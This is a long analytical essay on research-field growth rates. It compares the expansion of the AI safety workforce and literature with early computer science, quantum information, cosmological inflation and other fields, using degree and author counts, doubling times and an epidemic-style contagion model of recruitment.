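|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 5,652 | 39,121 | 24% |
| Master's | 2,603 | 7,101 | 12% |
| Doctorate | 244 | 248 | 0.2% |

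Universities awarded 23 bachelor's degrees in computer science for every doctorate at the start of this period and 158 at the end. Purdue University's *History of the Department* reports that about 80 to 100 freshmen a year chose computer science between 1970 and 1974, 150 a year between 1975 and 1977, and 300 in 1979.

In July 1980 the heads of computer science departments met at Snowbird, Utah, to discuss the problem. Fifty-six of the 83 departments in the United States and Canada that granted doctorates sent someone, according to the *ACM president's letter* in Communications of the ACM. According to the meeting's report, which Eric Roberts quotes in Stanford's *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?*, the two countries produced 248 doctorates in computer science in 1979. Fewer than 100 of those graduates chose an academic career, although more than 650 academic posts were open.

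According to the report, the number of US computer science faculty with doctorates also grew by 1% a year, from 805 in 1975 to 837 in 1979. American universities awarded 892 computer science doctorates over those four academic years, so the faculty grew by one person for every 28 new doctorates. Many of the graduates went to industry, while some replaced departing professors or taught at colleges that the count may not have covered.

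Companies were hiring the graduate students who would have become professors, and some of the professors too, a practice that became commonly known as "eating our seed corn". The ratio of nearly seven posts per candidate probably overstates the shortage at research universities, though. Denning's figures cover 53 departments that recruited in 1979–80. On average, each had 3.6 open posts, half of them to replace people who had left, and filled 2.5, or about 70%. Since the average department had lost 1.8 people, it ended the year slightly larger. The 650 posts presumably included many at smaller colleges, which had more trouble competing for candidates. Wellesley, for example, made six offers in 1982–83 before anyone accepted.

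The degree figures support the part of the warning about students. Master's degrees nearly tripled between 1975–76 and 1984–85 while the number of doctorates stayed about the same, as we would expect if students took a master's degree and then a job. The figures don't show that industry pay was the main reason, and Curtis had evidence against that. In an NSF survey of faculty who moved between universities and industry, the most important factors were what he called "institutional disincentives", such as insecure tenure, heavy teaching and difficulty getting travel funds. Research opportunities came second and salary third.

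Departments also made the problem worse by giving faculty more teaching. Curtis cites a survey of engineering schools in which 80% had increased teaching loads in response to rising enrolment, and 35% reported that faculty had less opportunity for research. He expected the results to apply equally to computer science departments. Heavier teaching made academic jobs less attractive, so more people left for industry, and those who stayed had even more students to teach. Graduate students saw their professors' working conditions and were put off academic careers.

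Industry could respond to a shortage much faster than universities because companies hired physicists, mathematicians and economists and trained them on the job. Curtis therefore saw no crisis outside education. Universities mostly accepted only people with doctorates in the subject, which took years to earn. He proposed giving good teachers with master's degrees permanent, respected posts, and pointed out that business schools managed with about one doctorate for every 200 bachelor's degrees.

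Some universities retrained professors from other fields to teach computing. Roberts cites a July 1984 *Chronicle of Higher Education* article reporting that nearly 400 professors of mathematics, physics, chemistry and other subjects were taking such courses that summer, well above the 251 doctorates awarded in 1983–84. The courses lasted from two weeks to three years part-time. The number of people teaching computer science would therefore have grown quickly in the early 1980s, even though the number with research training in it hardly grew.

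From about 1984 many universities restricted entry to computer science, and Berkeley at one point admitted only students with perfect grades. Bachelor's degrees in the subject peaked at 42,337 in 1985–86 and fell by 42% over the next eight years. Roberts argues that they fell at first because departments lacked the staff to teach all the students who were interested, and that many students later stayed away because they felt unwelcome. According to the National Academies, some people at the time thought the personal computer had made a degree less necessary for anyone who only wanted access to a machine. Enrolment limits explain the timing better, since student numbers kept rising for years after personal computers went on sale.

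### The recovery after 1985

According to NCES figures, doctorates rose 39% in 1985–86 alone and reached 627 in 1989–90. CRA says the warnings led NSF and companies to pay for research equipment and support doctoral students, sometimes on condition that the students went on to academic careers, and led universities to create new faculty posts.

These measures probably helped, but they don't explain the start of the recovery well. Students who received computer science doctorates in 1986 had spent an average of 6.4 years enrolled since their bachelor's degree, according to the National Academies. Most of them must have begun graduate study around 1980 or earlier, before the Snowbird report appeared in June 1981. New money could have persuaded some of them to finish instead of leaving with a master's degree, but the larger number of undergraduates in the late 1970s is at least as likely a cause.

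Faculty numbers recovered too. In 1989–90, the departments in the United States and Canada that granted computer science doctorates had 2,550 faculty members. After allowing for the Canadian departments, that suggests growth of roughly 11% a year from 837 in 1979, or a doubling every six or seven years. The comparison is rough because the 1979 figure covers only faculty with doctorates. In 1989–90, the departments still had more assistant professors than full professors, which is unusual in an established science.

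The size of the recovery also depends on the source. CRA says annual doctorates quadrupled to about 1,000 by 1990, which would mean growth of 15% a year during the 1980s. The NCES figures rise from 240 to 627, or 10% a year. CRA's number probably includes computer engineering and Canadian universities, though its account doesn't specify the coverage.

The two sources show opposite trends in doctorates between 1990–91 and 1996–97. CRA reports a 17% fall, from 1,074 to 894, whereas NCES shows a 27% rise, from 676 to 857. A mid-1990s CRA report on the Taulbee Survey described academic computing as having roughly reached a steady state. The NCES series supports this from 1994–95 onwards, with doctorates drifting down from 887 to 752 by 2001–02, while bachelor's degrees doubled over the same period.

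## How fast did quantum information grow?

Quantum information is the study of how to store, send and process information with quantum systems such as single atoms and photons. In 1994 Peter Shor devised an algorithm that would let a quantum computer factor large numbers quickly, and so break widely used encryption. This drew physicists and computer scientists to what had been a small theoretical topic, although nobody had yet built a quantum computer.

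In the decade after Shor's algorithm, the number of people who had ever published on quantum computing doubled roughly every two years. By the late 2010s, a similar count for a somewhat wider field took seven years to double, even though more people were joining it each year than ever before.

### Quantum computing authors up to 2005

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues made the most careful early count in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008). They searched the titles, subject terms and abstracts in several large databases of journal and conference papers for "quantum comput" with any ending. They removed duplicates and counted each author once, so their series is a running total that doesn't fall when people leave the field. *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008) reports 8,946 papers and 7,518 authors for 1967 to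 2005.

The search is narrow, since it counts a paper on quantum cryptography only if the paper also mentions quantum computing. Even by that definition, the number of authors is probably too low, because Bettencourt and Kaiser treated everyone with the same surname and first initial as one person. A later collection of quantum papers contains 13 different authors called M. Zhang, who would be counted as one under this rule.

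Bettencourt and colleagues published the yearly figures only as a graph, so the time from 100 to 1,000 authors is an estimate. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) give one point in between. They found that shared papers linked most people in quantum computing into a single network when the field had 171 authors. According to their 2008 report, collaboration didn't become denser before 1994–95, so the network probably formed then or soon after. The table assumes that it formed in 1995 and that the field had one author in 1967.

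| Period | Authors at the start | Authors at the end | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1995 | 1 | 171 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| 1995–2005 | 171 | 7,518 | 46% | 1.8 years |

Both rows are rough. With five authors in 1967, the doubling time before 1995 would be 5.5 years, and if the network joined up in 1997, the doubling time after that would be 1.5 years. **On these assumptions, quantum computing took roughly six to nine years to grow from 100 to 1,000 authors, and got there around the end of the 1990s.**

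In their 2008 paper, Bettencourt and colleagues found that in 1994–95 the number of papers began to rise faster than the number of new authors. They write in a note to their results that this happened when about 1,000 new authors were joining a year, which doesn't fit the total for 2005. If that many had joined in 1995 and in every year after, the total would be at least 11,000, not 7,518. The note may refer to a later year or to the running total.

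Shor's algorithm also can't explain all of the growth. Bettencourt and colleagues describe a roughly exponential rise from the late 1980s. Their contagion model, in which ideas spread from person to person like a disease, fitted best when new people became available to join the field from 1990. They date the real take-off to the mid-1990s and credit other advances as well, including Grover's search algorithm and the first experiments that ran quantum algorithms.

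### Authors since 1995

For later years, the best data on the number of authors cover a wider field. *A portrait of the collaboration network in quantum information* (Brito, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) counted everyone who had posted a paper in quant-ph, the quantum physics section of the preprint archive arXiv. The growth rates below are calculated from its running totals.

| Period | Authors at the start | Authors at the end | New authors a year | Annual growth | Doubling time |
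|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | about 300 | 3,720 | 680 | 65% | 1.4 years |
| 2000–2005 | 3,720 | 10,116 | 1,280 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 2005–2010 | 10,116 | 18,637 | 1,700 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| 2010–2015 | 18,637 | 30,009 | 2,270 | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 2015–2020 | 30,009 | 48,327 | 3,660 | 10% | 7.3 years |

The first row exaggerates the growth. The section had only 12 papers in 1994 and 335 in 1995, and many of its early authors must have worked on quantum physics before they began to post there. Membership of the Association for Computing Machinery grew quickly in its first years for a similar reason.

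The number of newcomers rose in every period, and rose fastest at the end. Percentage growth still fell because the running total was so much larger. In the curve fitted by Brito and colleagues, growth slows from about 28% a year in 2000 to 8% in 2020, although they call the expansion exponential.

The running total is also a poor measure of how many people were active at any one time. Most of the authors had written only one paper, and Brito and colleagues suggest that many of these were students. The section had 6,309 papers in 2020, which at the long-run average of 3.16 authors per paper means about 20,000 author names, and probably more, since teams had grown. If each active author contributed to two papers that year, 10,000 people or somewhat more were publishing, compared with a running total of 48,327.

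### Is quant-ph the same as quantum information?

The quant-ph section also includes work on the foundations of quantum mechanics and on the physics of atoms and light. Brito and colleagues accept this, but argue that the section represents quantum information fairly because shared papers link 87.5% of its authors in one network. This argument is weak, because a physicist who studies atoms for their own sake can join the network by writing one paper with someone who builds quantum computers. Bettencourt and Kaiser had already pointed to evidence that all of arXiv can form a connected network of this kind, though it plainly covers many fields.

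The two author counts can be compared for 2005, when quant-ph had 10,116 authors and the search for quantum computing had found 7,518. The counts are this close partly because the narrower search also covered earlier decades and papers that never appeared on arXiv.

The boundaries of quant-ph are also uncertain. Between 1994 and 2020, authors posted 53,980 papers to quant-ph alone. Another 26,185 belonged mainly to quant-ph but also to a second section, most often condensed matter physics, and 29,369 belonged mainly to another section but also to quant-ph. The field has between 54,000 and 110,000 papers, depending on which of these count.

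### Did papers grow at the same rate?

Paper counts cover a longer period and let us look at quantum technology separately. *Quantum technology 2.0* (Scheidsteger, Haunschild and colleagues, 2021) used 14 Web of Science searches to collect 54,598 papers from 1980 to 2018 on quantum information, computing, communication and sensing. The collection excludes most basic quantum physics and quantum chemistry.

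Before 1990, the field never had more than a dozen papers a year. Yearly output then grew 42-fold between 1991 and 2010, or 22% a year, doubling every 3.5 years. Over the same period, the Web of Science as a whole about doubled, and research on climate change grew tenfold.

Growth then slowed. The field averaged about 2,000 papers a year from 2000 to 2011 and 4,000 a year from 2012 to 2018. Yearly output took more than nine years to double, measured between the midpoints of those two periods.

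Scheidsteger and colleagues report doubling times of two years up to 1999, four years from 2000 to 2011 and seven years after that. But their table starts all three periods in 1980, and the doubling times match the running total of papers better than yearly output. For example, 28,132 of the 54,598 papers came out in the last seven years, so the total slightly more than doubled in that time. These doubling times are comparable with those for the running total of quant-ph authors, which also lengthened to about seven years.

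Google Scholar gives a much faster rate for recent decades. *Development of research network on Quantum Annealing Computation and Information* (2022) counts papers that contain the exact phrase "quantum-computing" and fits one exponential curve to the years from 1980 to 2021. The curve grows by 21% a year and doubles every 3.7 years. However, a single exponential curve can't show a slowdown. Bettencourt and Kaiser had also rejected Google Scholar as a source because it misclassified and omitted too many records.

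The number of papers may also grow faster than the number of people. In the series that ends in 2005, when the number of new authors a year doubled, the number of new papers a year eventually grew to about 2.6 times as many. Bettencourt and colleagues interpret this as rising productivity, but people who joined in earlier years also write some of the new papers. The ratio of new papers to new authors can therefore rise as a field ages, even if nobody writes more than before.

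More recent data suggest growth has picked up again. *Mapping the quantum computing landscape* (Conde-Torres, Seco-González and colleagues, 2026) finds modest growth until the early 2000s and exponential growth from about 2015, with the highest output in 2024, the last full year it covers. In 2008, Bettencourt and colleagues expected quantum computing to show some saturation within five to ten years. The slower growth of the early 2010s fits that forecast, but the later expansion doesn't.

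### Sensing, communication and hardware

The size of the field depends heavily on which technologies are included. Scheidsteger and colleagues report the following paper counts for 1980 to 2018. The counts for the four fields add up to more than the total because some papers belong to more than one field.

| Field | Papers | Papers in this field only | Doubling time of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
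| Computing | 21,786 | 16,545 | 7–8 years |
| Information science | 16,300 | 9,706 | 5–6 years |
| Communication and cryptography | 13,985 | 9,809 | 6–7 years |
| Measurement and sensing | 12,531 | 9,766 | 6–7 years |
| All four | 54,598 | – | 6–7 years |

Counting all four fields gives 2.5 times as many papers as counting computing alone, but it shortens the doubling time by only about a year, because the four fields grew at similar speeds. Leaving out papers that are only about sensing would lower the total by 18%.

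Conde-Torres and colleagues searched more broadly still, covering quantum hardware, software, sensing and communication. They used Scopus, another large index of publications, and found 31,662 papers by 66,171 authors between 1980 and May 2025. One of the papers, on a cryostat (a very cold refrigerator) for a neutrino experiment, has 288 authors, more than the whole quantum computing network had when it joined up. The paper is relevant to hardware because many quantum computers need similar cooling, but few of its authors can have been working on quantum computers.

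Yet this collection has 23,000 fewer papers than the one from the Web of Science, despite covering more topics and six more years. The choice of database and the exact search terms must therefore matter a great deal, so the 7,518 authors of 2005 and the 66,171 of 2025 shouldn't be treated as points in one series.

### Researchers and employees

None of these studies counts employees, so they don't show how large the quantum workforce is in 2025 or 2026. Author counts miss engineers at quantum companies who never publish, while counts of company staff include salespeople and accountants but leave out university researchers.

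Suppose a quantum company has 300 employees, of whom 100 do research and 40 publish. Its size is 300, 100 or 40, depending on whom we count. That choice can also change its growth rate. If the company hires 100 people to manufacture and sell its machines, its workforce grows by a third while its number of researchers stays the same.

In Germany, the one country for which Scheidsteger and colleagues had the data, companies accounted for only a small part of the published research. Among papers with only German authors, the share with a co-author from a company was about 2.3% in 2000–2011 and 4.3% in 2012–2018. The second figure is close to the average for all subjects. These figures probably understate the number of company researchers, since firms have reasons to keep some work secret.

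User counts are an even worse measure of the workforce. According to Conde-Torres and colleagues, cloud services for quantum computing had more than 600,000 registered users by early 2024, who had published nearly 2,900 papers. That is over 200 users per paper, and most users were presumably learning or just curious.

### A large host field and public money

Quantum information is a useful comparison for AI safety because its growth is recent and electronic databases cover nearly all of it. It could also draw on a large existing field, physics, whose researchers already understood quantum mechanics. Many of them could move into the subject without starting a new degree. Other researchers came from computer science, materials science and engineering.

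Quantum information also received large sums of public money before it had a mature product. In 2018 legislators approved two programmes of about 1 billion euros each, one of them in the EU, according to *The Landscape of Academic Literature in Quantum Technologies* (2019). The Canadian company D-Wave announced a commercial machine for one kind of quantum computation in 2011, but in 2026 Conde-Torres and colleagues still described noise and errors as the main limits on quantum computers.

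The 2018 programmes may have helped the latest expansion, but they came more than 20 years after the field started growing rapidly and about three years after output began to accelerate again.

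## Has AI safety grown faster than these fields at the same size?

By headcount, AI safety hasn't clearly grown faster than computer science or quantum computing did when they were small. Its technical workforce took about five to nine years to grow from 100 people to 600, while the nearest equivalents in the two older fields took four to eight years. The number of AI safety papers has risen faster than the number of quantum technology papers did, though much of that rise came from the growth of machine learning overall.

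### Comparing like with like

The table groups the fields by measure, because staff, authors and papers can grow at different rates within one field. Where a row has no figures, nobody seems to have published a comparable series.

| Measure | Field | Period | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | AI safety (technical) | 2022–2025 | 277 | 604 | 2.7 years |
| Research staff | Computer science (university faculty) | 1979–1989 | 837 | 2,550, with Canada | 6–7 years |
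| Research staff | Molecular biology | | | | |
| Research staff | Quantum information | | | | |
| Authors to date | AI safety | | | | |
| Authors to date | Quantum computing | 1995–2005 | 171 | 7,518 | 1.8 years |
| Papers a year | AI safety, narrow definition | 2020–2025 | 34 | 1,282 | 0.95 years |
| Papers a year | AI safety, broad definition | 2022–2025 | about 600 | over 2,000 | 1.7 years |
| Papers a year | Quantum technology | 1991–2010 | | 42 times the start | 3.5 years |
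| Doctorates a year | AI safety | | | | |
| Doctorates a year | Computer science (US) | 1965–1975 | 6 | 213 | 1.9 years |

Staff and papers are the only measures available for both AI safety and another field, and AI safety grew faster on both. The staff comparison is weak because the computer science figures cover only university departments, whereas McAleese's count of AI safety researchers includes companies, non-profits and government institutes. Computer science also had more people at the start of its period than AI safety had at the end. In 1975 its faculty was a little closer to AI safety's present size, but there was a shortage of academic recruits in the late 1970s, so those years are a poor guide to how fast a field of 800 people normally grows.

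The comparison of papers is firmer because it holds under both definitions of AI safety. Even under the broad definition, the number of papers published each year more than tripled in three years. Quantum technology would have taken about six years to grow that much at its average rate between 1991 and 2010. Molecular biology has no usable data series for any of these measures, so we can't tell whether AI safety has grown faster.

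### From 100 people to 600

Small fields tend to grow faster in percentage terms, so it is fairer to compare them from the point when each had about 100 people. The next table includes cosmological inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded extremely fast, because the field grew in an unusual pattern.

| Field | Measure | 100 to 600 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | technical staff | 5–9 years | |
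| Computer science | US doctorates to date | 4 years | 6 years |
| Quantum computing | authors to date | 5–8 years | 6–9 years |
| Cosmological inflation | authors to date | 3–4 years | 6–7 years |

The range for AI safety follows from its doubling time of two to three and a half years, since a sixfold increase takes about 2.6 doublings. At the same rates, the field would reach 1,000 technical researchers between early 2027 and early 2028. The computer science row uses a running total of doctorates from the US government's yearly figures. The total passed 100 in 1968, 600 in 1972–73 and 1,000 in 1974–75. Quantum computing has a range because it is uncertain when the field had 171 authors and how fast it was growing before then.

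Bettencourt and colleagues found that the number of authors publishing on cosmological inflation rose in nearly a straight line for more than 20 years, reaching 3,410 in 2005. That is about 140 new authors a year. At that pace, a field grows from 100 to 600 authors in three and a half years, but its annual growth rate falls to 23% at 600 authors and 4% at 3,410. A quick rise from 100 to 600 therefore doesn't prove that a field is growing exponentially.

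McAleese counts people currently working in the field, while the other rows count everyone who ever qualified or published. This difference affects comparisons of size more than comparisons of growth time. If a field grows at a steady rate and loses a steady share of its researchers each year, active researchers are a constant fraction of the running total, so both take equally long to grow sixfold. If a quarter of quantum computing's authors were active at any one time, the field would have had 100 active researchers in about 1997, when the running total was 400, and 600 in about 2002, when it was 2,400. That growth would have taken about five years, which is at the fast end of the range because it excludes the slow growth before 1995.

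The total for computer science has a different problem. It starts from zero in 1964–65, although people with degrees in mathematics or engineering were already doing computing research. If there were 200 of them throughout (a hypothetical figure), the field would have had 300 researchers in 1968 and 800 in 1972–73, and its doubling time over those years would be 3.0 years instead of 1.6.

### Does the starting figure change the ranking?

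Nobody knows exactly when AI safety had 100 technical researchers. The published estimates suggest dates between 2016 and 2022.

| Year with 100 people | Basis | Years to reach 600 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | McAleese's 2025 model, with organisations at constant size | 9 | 3.5 years |
| 2018 | his 2022 and 2025 counts, projected back | 7 | 2.7 years |
| 2020 | his 2025 list, with staff growing in a straight line | 5 | 2.0 years |
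| 2022 | Todd's first estimate | 3 | 1.2 years |

With a start in 2016, AI safety is probably the slowest of the four fields. With a start in 2018 or 2020, it falls within the range for quantum computing but is still slower than computer science and cosmological inflation. It comes first only if it had 100 people in 2022, and Todd himself later accepted a figure of about 300 for that year. **No credible starting date puts AI safety clearly ahead of the older fields.**

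### Compared with science as a whole

Derek de Solla Price proposed in his early work that science grows in proportion to its current size, and so by a constant percentage. Bornmann and colleagues cite a later review that puts the doubling time at 15 years. Their own estimate is 17.3 years, or 4.10% a year. Earlier work by Bornmann and Mutz gives 8 to 9% a year for the most recent period, which Bornmann and colleagues consider too high.

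AI safety's workforce grew by about 30% a year between 2022 and 2025, more than three times the higher figure. Quantum computing and early computer science also grew much faster than science as a whole. Science consists mostly of large, old fields, so a young field normally grows faster than the whole unless it stalls.

### How much of the growth comes from machine learning?

Machine learning is a harder baseline to beat. Five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026). That is growth of 26% a year, or a doubling every 3.0 years. The 2014 count is too low because one of the five, IJCAI, wasn't held that year. If IJCAI had added 400 papers, growth would have been 22% a year, with a doubling time of 3.4 years.

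Growth has been faster recently. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted 8,633 papers in 2022 and 20,160 in 2025, a rise of 33% a year. More than three quarters of the papers in their collection come from machine-learning conferences.

If machine learning doubles and the same share of its researchers work on safety, the number of safety researchers doubles too. To remove this effect, we can divide a field's growth by that of its host:

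1 + g(relative) = (1 + g(field)) / (1 + g(host))

For papers, the result is the growth rate of the field's share of all papers.

| Series | Period | Field's growth a year | Host's growth a year | Growth that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers, narrow definition | 2020–2025 | 107% | 24% | 67% |
| AI safety papers, broad definition | 2022–2025 | 49% | 39% | 7–10% |
| Quantum technology papers | 1991–2010 | 22% | 4% | 17% |
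| AI safety technical staff | 2022–2025 | 30% | 33% | −2% |

The host for quantum technology is the whole Web of Science, which stands in for physics. The broad definition has a range of 7% to 10% because Chalkidis and Søgaard's paper counts give 7%, while the rounded shares they report (9% and about 12%) give 10%.

With the host field's growth removed, AI safety still grew much faster than quantum technology under the narrow definition, but more slowly under the broad one. The narrow figure is probably too high because it also reflects the move from image classifiers to language models.

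The last row divides growth in people by growth in papers, which breaks the rule of comparing like with like. It is still informative if papers per author in machine learning have stayed roughly constant, as they have in computer science as a whole. AI safety's full growth range of 22 to 41% a year gives a remainder between −8% and 6%. The workforce seems to have roughly kept pace with machine learning, with no clear sign that its share has risen.

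AI safety more than doubled its technical staff in three years. This could have happened without machine-learning researchers becoming more interested in safety, because a field can grow a great deal without increasing its share of researchers.

### Has capability research grown faster still?

One commenter on McAleese's 2025 count suggested that research on making AI more capable is growing by 30 to 40% a year, faster than the 21% annual growth rate McAleese fitted for safety. The commenter noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the yearly number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years.

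These figures imply annual growth of 78% for OpenAI, 32% for a tripling over the same four years, and 41% for a doubling every two years. The commenter's estimate is close to the last two. The number of papers may have grown more slowly than the commenter thought, since the conference counts give a doubling time of about three years since 2014 and two and a half years since 2022.

A company's total staff is a poor measure of its researchers. OpenAI was mainly a research laboratory in 2021, but it has since built a large business around ChatGPT that needs salespeople, lawyers and customer support staff. If 200 of its 300 employees did research in 2021 and 1,000 of its 3,000 did in 2025, the number of researchers would have grown by 50% a year, compared with 78% for total staff. Total staff also includes the company's safety researchers. A sample of three successful companies leaves out newer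 companies, universities and nearly all of China.

The gap between capability and safety research also depends on which safety figure we use. McAleese's 21% comes from a model that overstates the field's past size. His direct counts give 30%, the bottom of the commenter's range. The claim is more convincing for OpenAI alone, where McAleese listed 20 safety researchers in 2022 and 15 in 2025. Both numbers may be too low, but safety's share of the staff almost certainly fell if the company was growing at roughly the rate the commenter gave. For the field as a whole, the comparison needs a count of capability researchers, which nobody seems to have made.

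### The comparison fields succeeded

People remember molecular biology, computer science and quantum information because they lasted. Bettencourt and Kaiser acknowledge that most new research directions lead nowhere, but seven of the eight fields they studied were successes. A benchmark of successful fields is probably too high, so AI safety would look faster next to a typical new field. But AI safety isn't a random choice either, because few people would have counted its workforce if it had stayed at 30.

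Even among successful fields, the choice of comparison matters: AI safety's growth would look slower next to research on carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes of carbon atoms, than next to quantum computing. Bettencourt and Kaiser's data on nanotube research start in 1992 and show 25,464 authors by 2005. The number of authors doubled every 1.6 years if the field had 100 in 1992, or every 1.2 years if it had ten.

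Cold fusion shows that fast growth is not always a sign of progress. In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Many researchers rushed to repeat the experiment, but most failed and soon left the subject. Bettencourt and Kaiser counted 1,637 authors and 871 papers up to 2005, which is nearly three times as many authors as there were technical AI safety staff in 2025. They published the yearly author counts only as a graph, but if two thirds of the authors joined within three years of the announcement, cold fusion passed 1,000 authors by 1992, faster than any field in the table of sizes.

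The running total hides the collapse. Patterns of collaboration are more revealing. Bettencourt and Kaiser counted the pairs of people who had written a paper together and fitted the formula

pairs = A × authors^α

where A is a constant. If α is above 1, the average author has more collaborators as the field grows. For quantum computing α was 1.21, so each doubling of the authors raised the number of collaborators per author by 16%. For cold fusion it was 0.99, which means hardly any change. The test isn't decisive, because research on H5N1 bird flu, a real disease, had an α of only 1.05. But it could be applied to AI safety papers, and it would add something that a growth rate can't.

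Fields can also decline slowly. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, studied papers on the preprint archive arXiv up to 2018. A curve that rises quickly and falls more slowly fit 66 of the 72 fields they tested. Some fields, such as research on the pricing of securities, rose and fell especially fast.

This doesn't show that most fields decline. Singh and colleagues started with 175 fields and kept only those that had a single peak at least three years before the end of the data, which excluded any field that was still rising. They also measured each field's share of arXiv, which doubled every six years, so a field whose share halves in six years still publishes as many papers as before.

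AI safety's share of conference papers was still rising in 2025 under both definitions, so a curve of this kind can't yet show when it will peak. A fairer benchmark would list new research topics as they appeared and follow all of them, including the failures. But Bettencourt and Kaiser think it is probably impossible to identify a field's earliest papers without knowing what happened later, because those papers still use the vocabulary of older fields.

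## What limits how fast a field can add researchers?

A field can only grow if people want to join it and somebody can train them. Bettencourt and colleagues built both conditions into the contagion model they fitted to quantum computing and other fields. AI safety has plenty of applicants, but most of the evidence suggests it is short of experienced people to supervise them.

### The contagion model

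The model divides people into four groups:

- S: people who might join the field
- E: apprentices, who have met the idea but haven't yet published on it
- I: active researchers, who publish and can recruit others
- R: leavers, who no longer publish on the topic

The letters stand for the epidemiologists' terms susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. N is the total of all four groups. The equations give the rate at which each group changes over time t, measured in years:

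dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

- Λ is the recruitment rate, at which new potential researchers appear.
- β is the contact rate, the number of apprentices each active researcher would bring in per year if everyone else were still available to join.
- κ is the rate at which apprentices become active researchers, so the average apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years.
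- ρ is the extra effect of further contact between apprentices and active researchers.
- γ is the exit rate, so the average researcher stays active for 1/γ years.

Bettencourt and colleagues used an epidemic model to study how Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation, spread among physicists. Physicists needed training before they could use the diagrams, and the model included a group of apprentices, which ordinary epidemic models often lack.

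At the start, nearly everyone is still available to join, and the ρ term is tiny because it multiplies two small groups. Apprentices and active researchers then grow together at a rate r that satisfies

(r + κ)(r + γ) = βκ

which gives

r = ½ × [√((κ − γ)² + 4βκ) − κ − γ]

The annual growth rate is e^r − 1. A field grows only if β is larger than γ, which means the average researcher brings in more than one successor before leaving. The ratio β/γ is the reproductive number, R₀.

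The table shows how each parameter affects growth, using invented values.

| Contact rate β | Apprenticeship | Exit rate γ | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 years | 0.10 | 30% | 2.7 years |
| 1.10 | 2 years | 0.10 | 60% | 1.5 years |
| 0.55 | 6 months | 0.10 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 0.55 | 2 years | 0.20 | 22% | 3.5 years |

The first row has the same growth rate as McAleese's unrounded counts of technical researchers, which rose from 277 in 2022 to 604 in 2025. At that row's contact rate, each researcher brings in one apprentice every 1.8 years. Doubling the contact rate increases growth more than cutting the apprenticeship to a quarter of its length.

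### What the model found in six fields

Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the model to the number of authors in six fields. The doubling times in the last column come from applying the early-growth formula to the fitted parameters.

| Field | β | Apprenticeship (years) | Active period (years) | R₀ | Early doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 13.41 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 | 0.5 |
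| Cosmic strings | 4.45 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Prions and scrapie | 0.69 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.47 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 0.99 | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Quantum computing | 3.78 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The contact rate was highest in the two purely theoretical fields, inflation and cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from the early universe). Bettencourt and colleagues think this is because a pencil-and-paper technique is easier to learn than how to run a laboratory.

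For quantum computing, the calculated doubling time is fairly close to the 1.8 years estimated from its author counts. For inflation it is far too short, since the number of authors rose in a straight line for 20 years. Inflation began with only about 930 potential recruits, and in the model most of them are used up quickly. Growth then depends on how fast new ones appear (7% a year), so a high contact rate can't keep the field growing quickly.

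Bettencourt and colleagues also found a simple relation between the numbers of new papers and new authors in a year:

new papers = C × (new authors)^a

where C is a constant. The exponent a was 1.37 for quantum computing in its later years, 1.32 for nanotubes, 1.28 for inflation, 1.13 for cosmic strings, 0.87 for H5N1 and 0.78 for prions. When the number of new authors doubled, the number of new papers therefore rose 2.5-fold in nanotube research but only 1.7-fold in prion research. Bettencourt and colleagues say an exponent below 1 typically indicates a dying subject, but they also describe research on H5N1 as growing fast with no sign of saturation.

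### Why a good fit proves little

The model fits all six fields well, but it has nine adjustable numbers for each field (five parameters and four starting values). In *The power of a good idea*, a set of slides about the model, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues quote John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five. H5N1 research started in earnest only after 1997, so its series probably has barely more than nine yearly points.

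They chose some features of the model after seeing the data. For quantum computing, they let the pool of potential researchers grow only from 1990, and they acknowledge that a longer apprenticeship or a changing contact rate might fit as well. The paper's recruitment rates are also inconsistent. Its text gives 40–50% a year for nanotubes and quantum computing, while its table gives 4% and 103%.

The exit rates look doubtful too. The rate for quantum computing implies that researchers stay active for ten months, which is plausible for someone who writes one paper but too short for a career. Bettencourt and colleagues seem to have fitted I, the number of active researchers, to a running total of authors, which doesn't fall when people leave.

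The model has no separate parameter for funding. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that money and media attention may explain the high exponents for nanotubes and quantum computing, and they note that prion research slowed when it became underfunded. But more money could raise recruitment, pay for more supervision or keep people from leaving, and the model doesn't separate these effects. It is more useful for tracking who enters and leaves a field than for forecasting.

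### Two thousand fellows a year

People usually enter AI safety research through fellowships, which support them for a few months while they do research under a mentor. A May 2026 review of AI safety hiring forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. It also reports, based on its author's unpublished research, that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, the largest programme, had 446 alumni in total by January 2026, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

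In the model's terms, S is large. MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications for 120 places in its summer 2026 cohort. That is more than three for every technical researcher counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

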